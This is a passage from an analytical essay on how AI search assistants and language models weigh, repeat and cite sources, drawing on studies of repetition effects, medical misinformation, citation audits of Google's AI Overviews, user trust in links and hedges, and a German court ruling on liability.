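| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 | Social media |
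| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 | Government |

Naming two users above a single table barely affected the models, but showing one user's table twice was enough to overturn the models' preference for the government source. The models were evidently responding to the amount of text rather than the number of people behind it.

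The odds calculation for a household tip shows how large a mistake this can be. When several texts make the same claim, their likelihood ratios multiply, but the ratio for each later text has to take the earlier ones into account:

ratio of the second text = P(second text | first text, X true) / P(second text | first text, X false).

In the earlier example, the forum post has a ratio of 3 and the prior odds that the tip is good are 1 to 4. If five people test the tip independently and each posts it, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, and the probability that the tip is good rises to 98%. If one person posts it and four others copy the post without checking, each copy has a ratio of 1, because the copiers would have posted it whether or not the tip was good. The probability then stays at 43%, the same as after the first post. A model that counts the copies as separate evidence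 puts it at 98%, more than twice what it should be.

Copies on the web are rarely identical. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested reworded copies with GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and about 15,000 web documents that argue for one answer or the other. For a sample of questions, Naphade gave each of four models up to ten documents that opposed its initial answer. The documents were either all different or all paraphrases of a single one. Every model changed its answer more often with the paraphrases, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer 69.8% of the time with paraphrases and 62.9% with different documents.

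Two things besides repetition could have affected this result. About three-quarters of the documents in GroupQA are weak by the collection's own ratings, so ten different documents will usually include some poor arguments, while ten paraphrases of a good argument are all good. The paraphrases were written by a language model, which may have made the argument clearer. Llama changed its answer more often for different documents when there were only one or two, as one would hope, but paraphrases had more effect as their number grew. Repetition had less effect when the model had first seen one document on each side, although paraphrases still sometimes swayed smaller models more than different documents did.

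GroupQA contains no publishers' names or dates, so the models had to guess from the text alone whether two documents had a common origin. A search system has the addresses and dates, and it can remove near-copies before the model sees them. That would help with a press release that twenty sites have reprinted, but less with bixonimania, where the same team produced blog posts and preprints with different texts. In the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, telling the model that repetition shouldn't influence its choice weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning, or further training, did better in the one small model they tried it on.

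### Doctors' notes and forum rumours

Preferring institutions to strangers can mislead a model when a false claim is written in an institution's style. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) drew this lesson from a study of 20 models in The Lancet Digital Health. Researchers led from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital and medical school, took real hospital discharge notes, and two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. The researchers also collected health rumours from public forums, and asked the models to identify any incorrect or fabricated medical information in the notes and the rumours.

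The models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of the prompts with discharge notes and 8.9% of those with forum rumours, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. However, the claims differed as well as the sources. As *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* explains, physicians wrote the false recommendations for the notes, whereas the 140 rumours were common ones that people had posted. One recommendation inserted into the notes was to avoid citrus fruit before a laboratory test, while one of the rumours involved putting garlic in the rectum. Any model could catch the garlic claim more easily, whatever its source, and the model's training data probably included pages debunking it.

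The study also included 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written or checked, and models rarely accepted the false claims in them. If a medical setting were enough to make a model accept a false claim, models should have accepted these more often. A fairer test would put the garlic claim in a discharge note and the citrus advice on Reddit.

The study's tests that changed the framing but kept the claim the same are better evidence. When the prompt added an appeal to authority, models accepted more of the false claims in the discharge notes and the scenarios. The appeal made no real difference for the forum rumours, perhaps because those were too familiar. Small models also raise the averages. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%.

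*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) separated style from content more carefully. Models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then estimated it. Only one source's message varied. One version described a sound method but reported an impossibly small margin of error. It gave a range of 0.06 percentage points from 2,400 customers, when the true range would be about four points.

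Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 all caught this mistake every time when reviewing the message alone. In the chat, the three Claude models questioned it in only 15% to 29% of their written reasoning, and often went along with the source anyway. In one example, Sonnet wrote that "something seems off" but still gave the figure significant weight. Across all subjects, including some with errors that the models rarely caught even in isolation, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Obvious jargon from the wrong field added almost none, so the models weren't accepting everything that sounded technical.

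Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist naming the exact errors to look for, and concluded that it produced blanket scepticism. Their figures suggest the scepticism was somewhat more selective. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the source in question, GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while its reliance on valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. Claude Opus's reliance on both fell, but by about twice as much for the impossible ones. The checklist is unrealistic, as the researchers say, because whoever writes it must already know what is wrong. But the results show that these two models could use their knowledge when the prompt pointed to it.

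### Real pages that disagree

Most of these experiments use invented facts or sources, but *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses real claims and sources. Its dataset, CONFACT, contains 611 claims for which Google's top results appeared to include pages on both sides. One is that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from the French national team over remarks by President Macron. An Iranian news agency reported that he had, and the BBC reported that he was taking legal action over the story.

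The researchers looked up publishers on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, and used the ratings at different points in a RAG system. The table shows the percentage of claims that each model judged correctly.

| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Remove pages from unreliable publishers | 71.5 | 78.4 | 77.7 |
| Add credibility to the ranking score | 67.8 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
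| Put the publisher's background beside each passage | 73.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

Giving the model background on the sources worked best, and ranking them by credibility made results worse. A trustworthy publisher's page may not address the claim, and a single score discards most of the information in a source's description. This counts against relying on a reliability prior like the one Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon proposed, at least where sources conflict.

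The gains are small, however. Nearly 80% of the claims in CONFACT are false, so a program that always answered "no" would score 79.5%, higher than almost every entry in the table. A majority vote among the passages scored about the same, apparently by answering "no" nearly every time. Ge and colleagues also report a measure that penalises always answering "no", and the background notes again raised Llama's and Mistral's scores on it by about two points. People found the task difficult too. The annotators who rated the publishers' credibility trusted about 70% of those that the website had flagged as unreliable.

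### Why the label has so little effect

Models can clearly tell good sources from bad when the difference in quality is large. They chose well between Britannica and fan fiction, and they consistently ranked governments above social media users. They may not be able to detect smaller differences, such as those between two news sites.

A model that can identify a flawed statistic when asked directly may still lack that knowledge while answering. Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect whether a statistic was valid from the internal activity of two open models. When the claim stood alone, probes trained on one subject could separate valid from impossible statistics in another fairly well, scoring 0.87 and 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With four sources in the prompt, they scored 0.52 and 0.56. For this kind of flaw, "the model knew but didn't act" is slightly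 misleading, because the probes could no longer detect the knowledge.

A second possibility is that models recognise a bad source and copy from it anyway. This fits Gemini's grant programme, and it is the best explanation of the repetition effect, in which repeating the text mattered far more than adding another source. It would also explain why reasoning helps with contradictions. A model that has just written "fan fiction is not a factual source" has that judgement in its prompt and can copy it when it answers. Ashkinaze and colleagues got some improvement by having models rate the source before updating their answers. Reasoning is an imperfect remedy, because a long chain of it can also contain the bad fact, which the model may copy instead.

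Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning changed almost nothing, which seems to contradict this. But the model in that experiment reasoned after giving its first answer, when it already had an answer to justify. Llama was also poor at explaining its answers. When asked which document had mattered most to its answer, it picked the right one for only 26% of questions.

The third explanation is that models are following instructions. Developers often tell models to stay grounded in the documents, meaning to answer from the retrieved text and not from their own ideas, and a model that obeys may not use its own judgement. The prompt in the SMeL Test is unlikely to have had this effect, since it made the documents optional and told the model to discard weak ones. Training could still have had it, because a model rewarded thousands of times for answering from the documents may keep doing so despite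 one sentence to the contrary. None of these experiments compares the same model before and after such training, which would settle the question.

Models' reluctance to say "I don't know" probably matters as well. Schuster and colleagues showed models two contradictory tables without sources, which gave no basis for choosing between them. When the option "Can't be answered" was added, eight of the 13 models still gave it an average probability of less than 10%. The same reluctance could also explain nearly all the errors in the SMeL Test's hardest task. The prompt there told models to write only the answer or "I don't know", so a model couldn't reply that the only figure it had found, $9.5 billion, came from a character in fan fiction. It had to either repeat the figure as a fact or withhold it. Rerunning the task with models allowed to name the source would show how many of them mistook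 the figure for a fact.

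## What citations and source labels tell the reader

The models in the SMeL Test could not name their source. Most search assistants can, usually with a link, but the link often gives the reader less information than it seems to.

### Three jobs for one link

A link may point to a page that supports the claim, which is called citation support. It may point to the page the model drew on, which is called citation faithfulness. It may also show what kind of page that is, such as a clinical guideline, a sales page or a joke.

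A linked page can support a claim without being where the model got it, or the reverse. For example, a model might remember from its training that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, then cite a page from an atlas. The page supports the claim, but the model didn't use it. Or a model might read a forum tip that calls for a teaspoon of bleach and write "a cup". The link to the forum correctly shows where the model got the tip, but the page doesn't support the answer.

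Google's answer about eating rocks did both of these things. It linked to a page that contained the advice and that the model had almost certainly used, but the link didn't show that the page was a joke. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google’s AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, describe a less obvious case from January 2026. They collected overviews on two conspiracy theories, one about the trails that aircraft leave in the sky and one about "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to control residents. One overview linked to a book for sale on Amazon by a prominent conspiracy theorist. Nearly every reader knows the name Amazon, but they can't use it to judge whether a book sold there is reliable.

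### How often the page supports the claim

In the largest audit of AI Overviews, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked whether the cited pages supported the overviews' claims. They sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into single factual claims and compare each claim with the text of all the pages cited in its overview. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

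| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Loosely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at around 10:30 p.m. |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024 |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it only loops around it) |
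| Not in any cited page | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS |

The last three rows total 11.0% before rounding, or about one claim in nine. An average overview contained 13 claims, so most overviews (58%) had at least one such unsupported claim.

The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower. The software didn't check social media pages, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, about 5.3% of claims would remain unsupported. Weather pages also change by the hour, so some forecasts that looked wrong were probably right when Google published them.

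Xu and colleagues also scored the credibility of the cited websites from 0 to 1, using a measure that combines several ratings of news sites. The sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same pages. But half of the ordinary links led to social media and similar platforms, and many of these were far down the page. The overviews scored slightly lower than the first three ordinary results alone (0.736 versus 0.753). The credibility of a source was also largely independent of how well it supported the overview's claims.

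A second audit found much weaker support. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and checked whether the cited pages supported 12,175 statements. An automatic checker found support for 47.1% of them. The checker was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of about 12 points either way. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. Google's overview included advice to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages gave.

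In the first audit, by contrast, cited pages supported nearly 95% of health claims. That figure comes from only 74 overviews, because people searched mostly for sports and entertainment that spring. The second audit also used harder questions, which came from a test for medical chatbots, and half ran to 31 words or more. The two audits may also have set different standards. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited anywhere in the overview contained it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked for each statement in the pages attached to it, as a reader does when opening the link beside a sentence.

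Neither audit tested whether the reader could tell what kind of page a link led to. A claim copied accurately from a short story would count as supported in both.

### Whether the model used the page

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against physicians' lists of what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. The correlation between how well the cited pages supported an overview and its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. One might expect a higher correlation if the model had built its answers from those pages. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2%.

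One possible reason is that the model answers mostly from its parameters. Another is that Google's system writes the answer first and then looks for pages that agree with it. Agnoli and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right. The pages may also be out of date or incomplete. The same lack of connection between citing and accuracy appears in news chatbots. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* reports that GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. With only six models, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate link.

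To find out whether a model used a page, someone has to look inside the model. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) did this in *How Do LLMs Cite?* with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, and ran each question twice. In one run the prompt included a one-sentence document with the answer, and in the other an irrelevant sentence with the same structure. They told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

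They then copied the model's internal activity at one point from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. At the end of the answer, the model could either open a citation or finish the sentence with a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured how strongly it favoured the citation, and calculated how much of the difference between the two runs each copied piece accounted for:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant).

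If the preference for citing is −2 with the irrelevant sentence and 4 with the relevant one, the difference is 6. If the copied piece moves the preference from −2 to 1, the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

The word "Uganda" in the question was one of the most important points. The question was identical in both runs, yet copying the activity at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. The model had apparently marked the name as one that also occurred in the document. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important, although a faithful citation should depend on it. Van Dort and Heuss also restored over 90% of missing citations by amplifying the parts of the model that favoured citing, with hardly any effect on the answers. This suggests that writing the answer and deciding to cite are at least partly separate processes.

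The evidence is limited to one small model, and van Dort and Heuss did not trace how it produced the answer. Their irrelevant sentences were also about other subjects, so a matching name reliably indicated relevance. A sentence that named Uganda without giving its capital would have been a harder test. Still, if larger models work similarly, telling them to cite only what they used won't guarantee that they do.

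When a system adds a citation after writing its answer, the reader can still open the page and check it. But the citation's presence alone is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the system searched for a page that agreed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a search finds an agreeing page for 95% of true answers and 60% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so seeing a link should raise a reader's confidence in an answer from 80% to only 86%.

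### What a link does to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect people's trust in a chatbot's answers. They had 303 participants put ten questions each to a website that ran on ChatGPT and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The citations were small numerals, and the web address appeared only when the participant moved the mouse over one. Once an answer was finished, the software searched Google for matching pages to cite. For nearly half of the participants who saw citations, it then replaced those pages' addresses with ones from other people's questions.

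Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations added about 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. On its own, 0.13 is too small to support their conclusion that even random citations raise trust, especially as the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people.

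The quarter-point gap in trust between answers with relevant and random citations, though, is probably due in large part to chance differences between the groups. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 9.8% of the answers that had any, so in the other 90% they couldn't have known that an address was irrelevant. For the checked answers alone to produce the gap, trust in them would have had to fall by nearly three points, but with random citations it averaged 7.55, roughly half a point below the usual level. The effect of an unchecked citation may therefore be close to 0.4 points whether or not the citation is relevant.

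People who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but they may have checked because they already doubted it. Nobody was assigned to check, so the result doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Finding an irrelevant citation also did little lasting damage to trust, as participants who had checked a random citation rated the next few answers about as highly as before.

A much larger experiment supports the view that relevance makes little difference. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people, chosen to represent American adults, text from AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links to the same text raised people's trust in it and their willingness to share it. Broken or invented links raised both as much as valid ones did.

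The effect was statistically clear for three topics (inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs lost to AI) but not for the other six, possibly because people had firmer views on some of those. It was larger among people without a college degree. Links encouraged participants to click more and spend longer on the answer, but the extra attention evidently didn't help them spot the bad links.

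### How many people open the link

Outside experiments, few people click on cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed browsing by 900 American adults during March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in an AI overview in about 1% of their visits to pages with an overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. On a phone, the sources might be hidden until the user tapped "Show more".

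The 1% is probably a little low. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that researchers repeated the searches in April and recorded at most three cited links for each, so they would have missed a click on a fourth source or on one that had since disappeared. The figures also can't show that overviews caused people to click less, because Google shows overviews mostly for questions, and people may need fewer clicks to answer those.

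Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a randomised experiment to test how overviews affect clicks. In January 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension that silently hid every overview for some of them. On searches that triggered an overview, people made an average of 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when it was hidden and 0.38 when they could see it. Those who never saw overviews were just as satisfied with their searches. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen reported that links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that means all clicks on pages with an overview, it is roughly three clicks per hundred such searches.

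Low click rates can have causes other than carelessness. Someone who wants to know when a film came out, for example, has little reason to read a second page. A better test is whether people check the sources when asked to judge if an answer is right. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge answers from nine chatbots. The students used references most with ChatGPT, but still hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction stayed high, mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are far too few to rank the chatbots, but these students mostly didn't open the sources even when asked to judge accuracy.

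### Hedges and confidence

If readers won't open the source, the assistant could express its doubts in the answer instead, since wording affects how much people rely on a reply. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw a geography question and the start of a model's reply, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the reply or look up the answer later. In every language tested, they relied more on strongly worded replies than on weak or moderate ones.

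But an assistant can make people more cautious without making them better at spotting mistakes. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and could word them in three ways. The rates at which people follow the answers under each wording are invented.

| Wording | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Share of followed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 72 | 18 | 80% |
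| A hedge on every answer | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Hedges mainly on the wrong answers | 68 | 6 | 92% |

A hedge on every answer prevents six mistakes but loses 24 good answers. That might be worthwhile for drug doses but hardly for recipes. The earlier studies reviewed in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) resemble the second row more than the third, because hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. In another study in that review, people followed high-confidence recommendations more than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better. The cases the AI was unsure about were hard for them too, so knowing when to doubt it didn't help them find a better answer.

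Li and Aral highlighted text in orange where the model's confidence was low and, for some participants, also in green where it was high. Both versions lowered trust, and orange alone lowered it more. Participants who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the answer. They may have taken the colours as a reminder that a machine could be wrong, but not known what to do about it. Li and Aral measured trust, not whether participants judged the answers correctly, so some of the lost trust may have been deserved.

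A hedge also leaves out the reason for doubt. "This may not be accurate" could mean that the source was a forum, that two guidelines disagree, or that the advice is right only for adult men. Readers can resolve the doubt by considering their own circumstances only in the last case.

### What people remember a month later

Even a reader who notices the source may not keep it in mind. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the classic experiment, in which Yale students read articles on questions such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students believed the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others believed it came from Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper. Both groups learned the facts equally well. Immediately afterwards, the net share of students who had moved towards the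 article's view was about 23% for trusted sources and 7% for distrusted ones. Four weeks later, the difference had practically disappeared, because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen.

Many students could still name the source when asked, but they had stopped connecting it with the opinion. The result is often summarised as remembering the message and forgetting the source, which isn't quite right. In a follow-up published in 1953, Herbert Kelman and Hovland reminded some listeners of who had given a talk they heard three weeks earlier. For those listeners, trusted speakers were again more persuasive than distrusted ones.

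The rise in agreement with distrusted sources, known as the sleeper effect, later proved hard to reproduce. In 1988, Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues showed that the effect appeared reliably when people learned the reason for distrust after reading the message, but usually didn't when they learned it beforehand. Presumably people who know in advance that a source is doubtful argue with it as they read.

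These experiments used essays and speeches, not two-line answers on a phone, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The order probably still matters for assistants, which tend to put links after the sentences they support. In Ouyang and Narechania's sample, only two of the nine chatbots showed references before the answer. A reader who never noticed the source is worse off than Hovland and Weiss's students, because a later reminder can't help them recall it.

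### Where the signal has to be

Suppose an overview gives a dose that is safe only under supervision, and the warning is only on the cited page. At the rate Chapekis and colleagues found, about ten of every 1,000 people who see the overview would open a source, and some of those would open a different one. Even at triple that rate, at least 970 would miss the warning. Links are useful for the few readers who want to check, and for journalists and researchers who find mistakes for everyone else, but the overview itself needs to state any condition that affects whether the advice is safe.

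A visible label reaches far more people, but it can also lead them to trust advice that doesn't deserve it. Li and Aral did not test titles such as Google's "Expert Advice", but if invented references can raise trust as much as real ones, there is little reason to expect readers to discount an unjustified title. Most readers won't check whether a label is justified, so the company that displays it has to do so.

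Showing the evidence may work better than either. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that analyses website visits and lets users hover over a claim to see how it was calculated. In two online experiments, these citations tended to raise people's ratings of correct claims. When the system also highlighted inconsistencies between a claim and its evidence, ratings of incorrect claims fell. This is the pattern in the third row of the hedging table, although the experiments measured people's opinions about data, not what they did next. The drop in ratings also required a system that could detect the inconsistency, which is much easier when the source is a table of website visits than when it is a joke.

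Designers still tend to hide useful source information behind a click. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed people three ways for a chatbot to present its sources. In two of them, clicking a citation or highlighted text opened a panel with an excerpt from the page. In the third, a small bubble under the answer showed only the word "Researched" until someone clicked it to open a list of the sources.

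## When an answer should state its source, and in what words

Someone asks an assistant how to store peeled garlic in oil. A common answer is to keep it in a jar on the kitchen shelf, but garlic stored this way can cause botulism, a rare illness that paralyses people and sometimes kills them.

Garlic grows in soil and can carry spores of the bacterium that causes botulism. Oil keeps air away from the spores, and garlic contains too little acid to stop them growing. In a warm kitchen they can produce a poison that nobody can see, smell or taste. In 1985, more than 30 people got botulism from garlic in oil that a Vancouver restaurant had left unrefrigerated. The National Center for Home Food Preservation, an American university service, tells home cooks to keep garlic in oil in the fridge for no more than four days, or to freeze it.

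Now suppose that the assistant's search returns one of these four pages, all invented:

- A parody of a lifestyle column tells readers to leave the jar on a sunny windowsill for a month, "or until it hums".
- In a novel, a grandmother in Liguria keeps cloves under oil on the shelf above her stove all winter.
- On a home-canning forum, a member purées garlic with oil, freezes it at once and finds that it stays soft enough to spoon out. Someone replies that they have kept theirs in a cupboard for 20 years without trouble.
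- A manual for commercial kitchens allows months at room temperature, but only after the cook has soaked the garlic in acid until its pH is 4.6 or lower, and has checked the batch with a meter. (A lower pH means more acid, and the bacterium can't grow below 4.6.)

A careless summary could turn any of the four into the same sentence: garlic keeps for a long time in oil at room temperature.

### The argument for stating the source

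The case for telling the user about the source has three premises:

1. The source often affects whether the advice is right, and for whom.
2. The user often can't recover the source from the answer.
3. An answer without the source turns someone else's remark into the assistant's own assertion.

If all three hold, the assistant should tell the user any fact about the source that would change what the user does, unless it has already taken that fact into account.

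The first premise combines two claims. Where advice comes from can affect whether it is right for anyone, as with the parody, which the assistant can handle on its own by ignoring the page. It can also affect whom the advice is right for. The assistant can't tell whether the manual's advice suits the user without knowing whether they own a pH meter. So the premise supports preserving source context in every case, but signalling it only when the user has something left to decide.

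The second premise holds even when an answer includes a link. Very few people click links, as Chapekis and colleagues found, and a voice assistant may offer nothing to click. An assistant may also have blended several pages into one sentence. More basically, a home cook who reads that garlic keeps for months has no reason to suspect that the original had a condition about acid, and so no reason to look for it.

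The third premise relies on Searle's account of assertion as a commitment to truth. The novelist never vouched for keeping garlic in oil on the shelf above the stove. If the assistant writes "Garlic keeps all winter under oil", it adds a commitment that no one had made before. The user takes the sentence as a claim, and a company can answer for it, even if a sceptic is right that software can't commit itself to anything because nobody can sensibly blame a program. A German court recently held one company answerable for what its software had claimed.

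### The Munich ruling

According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google's AI Overviews wrongly linked two publishers to scams and shady business practices. Zeller's *German Court Rules That Google Is Liable for False Statements* reports that the Regional Court of Munich found Google directly liable in a preliminary ruling on 28 May 2026.

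Under German case law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages is a "passive conduit", liable only if it fails to act after being told of an obvious violation (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). Google argued that it belonged in this category because it had not adopted the featured content as its own. The judges disagreed because Google's system evaluates the results, rewrites them in its own words and arranges them in a structured format. In a translation quoted in PC Gamer's *Google claims most users know information generated with AI should not be*, they called the overviews "independent, new, and substantive statements" and reasoned that Google alone influences the algorithms behind them.

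The court also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The German broadcaster DW reports that the judges considered the overview "a self-contained statement" and found that it gave readers no sign that the content might be unreliable. Readers' ability to check a statement does not normally free whoever made it from liability.

The injunction took effect immediately. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that Google faces fines of up to $285,000 if it repeats the false statements, must pay 80% of the costs, and plans to appeal. Google told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, which is roughly the description the court had rejected.

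The ruling supports the third premise, but it is one regional court's preliminary decision on false claims about businesses. A cook with botulism would bring a different kind of case and might lose.

The ruling also doesn't establish that naming the source would have protected Google. Attributing the accusation to one anonymous critic would at least have hinted to readers that it might be unreliable. But in many countries, people who repeat a damaging accusation can be liable even if they name its original source. Companies could also respond by putting "according to the web" in front of everything, which might satisfy their lawyers but wouldn't help a cook judge advice about garlic.

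### Objections to signalling

Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who makes it, and logicians call rejecting a claim merely because of its source the genetic fallacy. The same reasoning seems to apply to the claim about garlic.

The source doesn't matter for an argument the reader can follow, so the explanation about spores, air and acid is equally good in a manual or a novel. But "four days" rests on other people's knowledge of how fast bacteria grow, and neither the cook nor the assistant can test it during the conversation. Anyone who accepts the number is relying on whoever supplied it, so the supplier's record is part of the evidence. The objection does support giving the reason when the assistant can, because the reason is often more useful than the source. Learning that oil keeps air out, unlike learning that the advice came from a manual, lets a cook see that fresh basil or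 chillies in oil may be dangerous too.

Another objection is that an assistant that has checked a piece of advice should give it as its own, just as a pharmacist tells a customer to take a tablet with food without citing a textbook. This seems right for most answers, provided that the assistant checked the advice by doing more than finding copies of it.

Even a thorough check doesn't remove the conditions on advice. If an assistant confirmed the manual's instructions with a microbiologist, the instructions would still apply only to acidified garlic. Some users also need the source's name. A health inspector won't accept a chatbot's word for a procedure, so a café owner may have to show where it came from.

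#### Clutter

People soon stop reading warnings that appear on everything, and they also complain about them. In March 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. OpenAI also promised that the update would give web answers better context, so it evidently thinks an assistant can add context while cutting caveats.

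A rough calculation helps to separate the two. Let p be the share of readers who make a better decision because of some extra words, b the average benefit to each of them, and c the cost of the words to every reader. The words are worth including if

p × b > c.

The condition "only if you have acidified the garlic and checked it with a meter" takes about three seconds to read, so a million readers spend some 830 hours on it, or 35 days. If one reader in a hundred would otherwise have put a jar of untreated garlic on the shelf, and one such jar in 10,000 causes botulism (both figures are invented), the condition prevents one case. Botulism can keep a person on a ventilator for weeks and may kill, so the condition is worth including, though by a smaller margin than one might expect for such a dangerous food. A note that the assistant also found a parody and ignored it would take about as long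 to read and prevent no harm.

The formula leaves out how notes affect each other. If an answer has five notes and a hurried reader takes in one of them at random, the note about acid reaches only a fifth of such readers. So the clutter objection is a strong reason to be selective, and the assistant should first drop the notes that change nobody's decision.

#### Lay knowledge

Source labels could also worsen what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she describes it as giving a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person speaking. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury will not believe Tom Robinson, a black man, whatever the evidence shows.

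For Fricker, a listener who innocently misjudges a speaker's credibility has made an error but not committed a testimonial injustice. A ranking formula that marks down all forum posts is therefore not an obvious example. It comes closer if it has the effect of discounting knowledge held mainly by people without credentials, such as the women who have done most of the world's food preserving at home.

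The remedy is to ask what a person was in a position to find out. Take the two forum members. The one who freezes garlic purée sees whether it is soft every time she opens the freezer, so after a few dozen batches she knows the answer about as well as a laboratory would. The one with the cupboard has made, say, ten jars a year for 20 years, or 200 in all. If one jar in 10,000 causes botulism, the chance of 200 jars without trouble is

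0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98.

If the jars were perfectly safe, the chance would be 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Twenty years of honest experience is therefore almost no evidence that the jars are safe. The replies also exclude anyone who died of botulism. The forum deserves a lot of trust about texture and very little about rare poisoning, and a single credibility score can't represent both.

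Signalling can even help lay people. Fricker also objects to treating a person as a mere source of information, rather than as someone who knows something and tells others. An assistant that repeats the freezer tip without saying where it came from treats the woman who worked it out in roughly this way, whereas "home canners report" gives people like her some credit.

#### Fake labels and exposed writers

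Anyone can fake a source label. The bixonimania team invented a university post for its author, and someone selling dangerous jars could just as easily call a web page a "professional kitchen manual". If the assistant repeats that description, the answer may be worse than one with no source, because the assistant adds its own credibility to a false description.

The assistant can avoid some of this by describing only what it has established, as in "a page that calls itself a professional manual", which is clumsy but accurate. Finding the same rule in a food-safety agency's publications is better still, because the agency's web address is much harder to fake than a title. A determined forger could get around both measures, but hiding the source wouldn't stop the forger either, and the forged advice would then reach the user with no source for anyone to investigate.

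The last objection is that naming a source can also cause context collapse that harms the writer. Suppose the woman with the freezer tip mentions in the same post that she started cooking in small batches when chemotherapy took away her appetite. She wrote for a few dozen regulars. If an assistant shows her handle beside a quotation, thousands of strangers can learn about her cancer, and so can a neighbour who recognises the name.

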